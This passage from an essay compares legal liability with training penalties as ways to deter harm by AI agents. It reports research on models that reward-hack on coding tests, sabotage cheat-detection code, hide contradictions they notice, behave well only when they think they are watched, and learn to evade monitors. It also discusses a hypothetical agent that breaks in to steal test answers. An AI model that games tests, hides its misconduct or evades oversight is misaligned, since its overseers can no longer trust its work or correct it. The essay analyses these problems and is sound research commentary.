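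OpenAI has responded to this risk by giving up some penalties. According to Hochberg, when its misalignment monitors flag an attempt in training, OpenAI leaves the attempt's reward unchanged, because a penalty might teach the model to hide its misconduct. A court rarely has to leave misconduct unpunished in order to keep detecting it.

### An update changes the agent

A court fine leaves a haulier with less money but the same preferences, and the haulier takes care next time to avoid another fine. A training update changes the AI agent's weights rather than taking anything from it, so the agent behaves differently afterwards, even in situations where no penalty applies.

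A trained agent may therefore not respond when the stakes change. Suppose a developer trains the migration agent with a charge of 500 and then sells it to a hospital, where lost data would cost 5,000. A strictly liable firm would recalculate that each migration with the check now costs 1 + 50 = 51, and would decline any job worth less. The agent may go on accepting jobs worth 6 out of habit. It could instead have learned a general rule for weighing risks, but a trainer who has seen its behaviour only at a charge of 500 can't easily tell whether it learned the habit or the rule.

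Unlike a parking fine, an update can also change behaviour unrelated to the charge. Hochberg cites an experiment in which models learned to cheat in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. When asked to write a program to detect such cheating, the model in the main experiment tried to sabotage the program in 12% of trials. After standard safety training, the models behaved well in conversations but not when they worked as agents.

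Researchers are starting to measure these effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. If such methods become reliable, a trainer could check whether penalizing an agent for lost data had made it more careful or only better at hiding losses. Courts have no comparable way to inspect how a fine has changed the person fined.

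### Making agents pay damages

Today the law makes people and companies pay for what AI agents do. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend, while the agent lost nothing. Yao also notes that a California law, AB 316, stops developers and users from escaping liability merely by arguing that the AI system acted autonomously.

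Some scholars would hold an AI agent's developer or user vicariously liable, as an employer is for an employee, when the agent does something that would be a tort if a person did it. Ramakrishnan sees no conceptual obstacle to this when the wrong is intentional, such as hiring a hitman, because an agent that pursues ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious.

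Negligence is harder to apply, because a court would need a standard of care for the agent. One proposal compares its error rate with that of competent professionals. In Ramakrishnan's hypothetical, nearly all competent doctors use the same diagnostic model, so its error rate would be the professional standard and the model could never be negligent. For an agent that runs a smart home and burns it down, there may be no sensible comparison. Strict liability would avoid these problems because it doesn't require a standard of care.

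An agent that had to pay penalties itself would be judgment-proof unless it had assets. Suppose the migration agent has an account and forfeits up to 500 from it whenever it loses data. With 20 in the account, the check reduces its expected loss by only 3% × 20 = 0.6, so the agent skips it. The agent needs more than 33 in the account before the check is worthwhile, and 500 before it declines the right migrations.

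If the agent's owner funds the account and gets back whatever the agent doesn't lose, the owner is the one who pays any penalty. The account may still be useful, much like a deposit from the owner. But it could be harmful if it replaced the owner's liability, because a company could then do its most dangerous work through agents with almost no money.

It is also unclear which agent should pay. A developer can run a thousand copies of a model, start a new copy for each job and delete it afterwards. A penalty would do little to deter a copy that will be deleted before the court gives judgment. A court could charge all the copies together, but it would have to decide whether a model still owes the debt after it is retrained.

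In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) propose that future AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for torts, mainly to prevent conflict with humans rather than to compensate accident victims. They model humans and a capable AI system with conflicting goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best to disable the other even though both would be better off at peace. If the two sides can trade under contracts the law enforces, each may gain more from continuing to trade than from attacking.

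The proposal would also give AI systems something a court could take away. But taking an agent's money affects its behaviour only if the money matters to its goals. A trainer could arrange this by making the account balance part of the reward, but could instead subtract the cost of lost data from the reward directly, without a bank account or court.

Liability for agents would therefore be most useful where training had failed and an agent already had long-term goals that its developer hadn't intended and couldn't remove. If the agent needed money to pursue those goals, the prospect of paying damages would give it a reason to avoid harm. Salib and Goldstein have such systems in mind. Their argument doesn't require an agent to care about its victims, but it does assume that the agent can't get what it wants more easily by evading the law. That assumption becomes less safe as agents become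 more capable.

### When an agent gains more than it pays

Even a perfectly enforced penalty does not change an injurer's aims. An injurer that gains more from causing the harm than it loses from the penalty will cause the harm and accept the penalty. Economists regard this as an advantage when the injurer is a haulier, because the haulier's benefit from a trip counts as a benefit to society.

An AI agent may be rewarded for something that has no value to anyone. Suppose a trainer awards an agent 1,000 points for passing a test and deducts 500 if it breaks into a company to steal the answers. The deduction equals the harm, as strict liability requires, but the agent still comes out 500 points ahead by breaking in. Society bears the harm and gets only a meaningless test score.

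A trainer can correct this more easily than a court could, because the trainer sets both the reward and the penalty. It can cancel the 1,000 reward whenever there is a break-in, or make the penalty larger than the reward. Either change turns the price into a sanction, so the trainer has to decide that breaking in is wrong however much the agent gains. The trainer must also detect enough break-ins. If it detects a third of them and the agent keeps the 1,000 even when caught, the penalty has to be more than 3,000.

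Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that the size of the penalty is only part of the problem. If breaking a safety rule still raises average reward after penalties, training can favour agents that treat the rule as an obstacle to get around rather than as evidence of what people want. Better monitors help, but more training can make agents better at evading them. Baum adds that safety training may not fix this, because an agent that can recognise such training may learn to respect the rules only during it.

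The argument is an analysis of incentives, and it doesn't show how often training produces such agents. It does show that a charge for harm can't settle whether a migration agent makes the check to protect the data or only to avoid the charge. Agents with either motive behave identically in training and earn the same reward, but they may behave differently once they can tell that nobody is scoring their work.

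Some current models respond to whether they expect to be caught. *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's decisions to exploit flaws in a task depend partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. Other evidence is less clear. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. Telling the models that a human auditor would review every change had no statistically significant effect on cheating after correction for multiple comparisons. The notice didn't threaten any particular penalty, so this is only a weak test of deterrence.

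Legal penalties work more easily on people than on AI agents, because people seldom rely on the law alone to decide what to do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares a badly specified reward to a contract that doesn't cover every situation. A worker asked to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because the worker knows what the employer would want, what other people would think, and what a court would probably read into the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no incentive to avoid the vase.

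Charging an AI agent for broken vases would fix that case, and charging it for all damage would fix many others. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work because culture and law fill their gaps, and that AI systems need some way to fill such gaps too. Accident law also relies on this help, since damages only have to influence people who mostly don't want to hurt anyone and would be ashamed if they did. We have little experience of using damages to control someone who lacks these inhibitions and is very good at hiding what they have done.

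Ozer and Nti's experiment shows that filling a gap in the instructions can make a large difference. Two Claude models never cheated, but GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of attempts respectively. Those three recognised the contradiction between the specification and the tests in their reasoning 95% of the time, but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, none of the five models, nor two others, cheated in 280 further attempts.

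That sentence defined correct conduct, and in this experiment it worked far better than the warning about an auditor. But Ozer and Nti could write it because they had created the contradiction themselves. A company that gives an agent access to its database may not discover what its instructions left out until after the data are lost.
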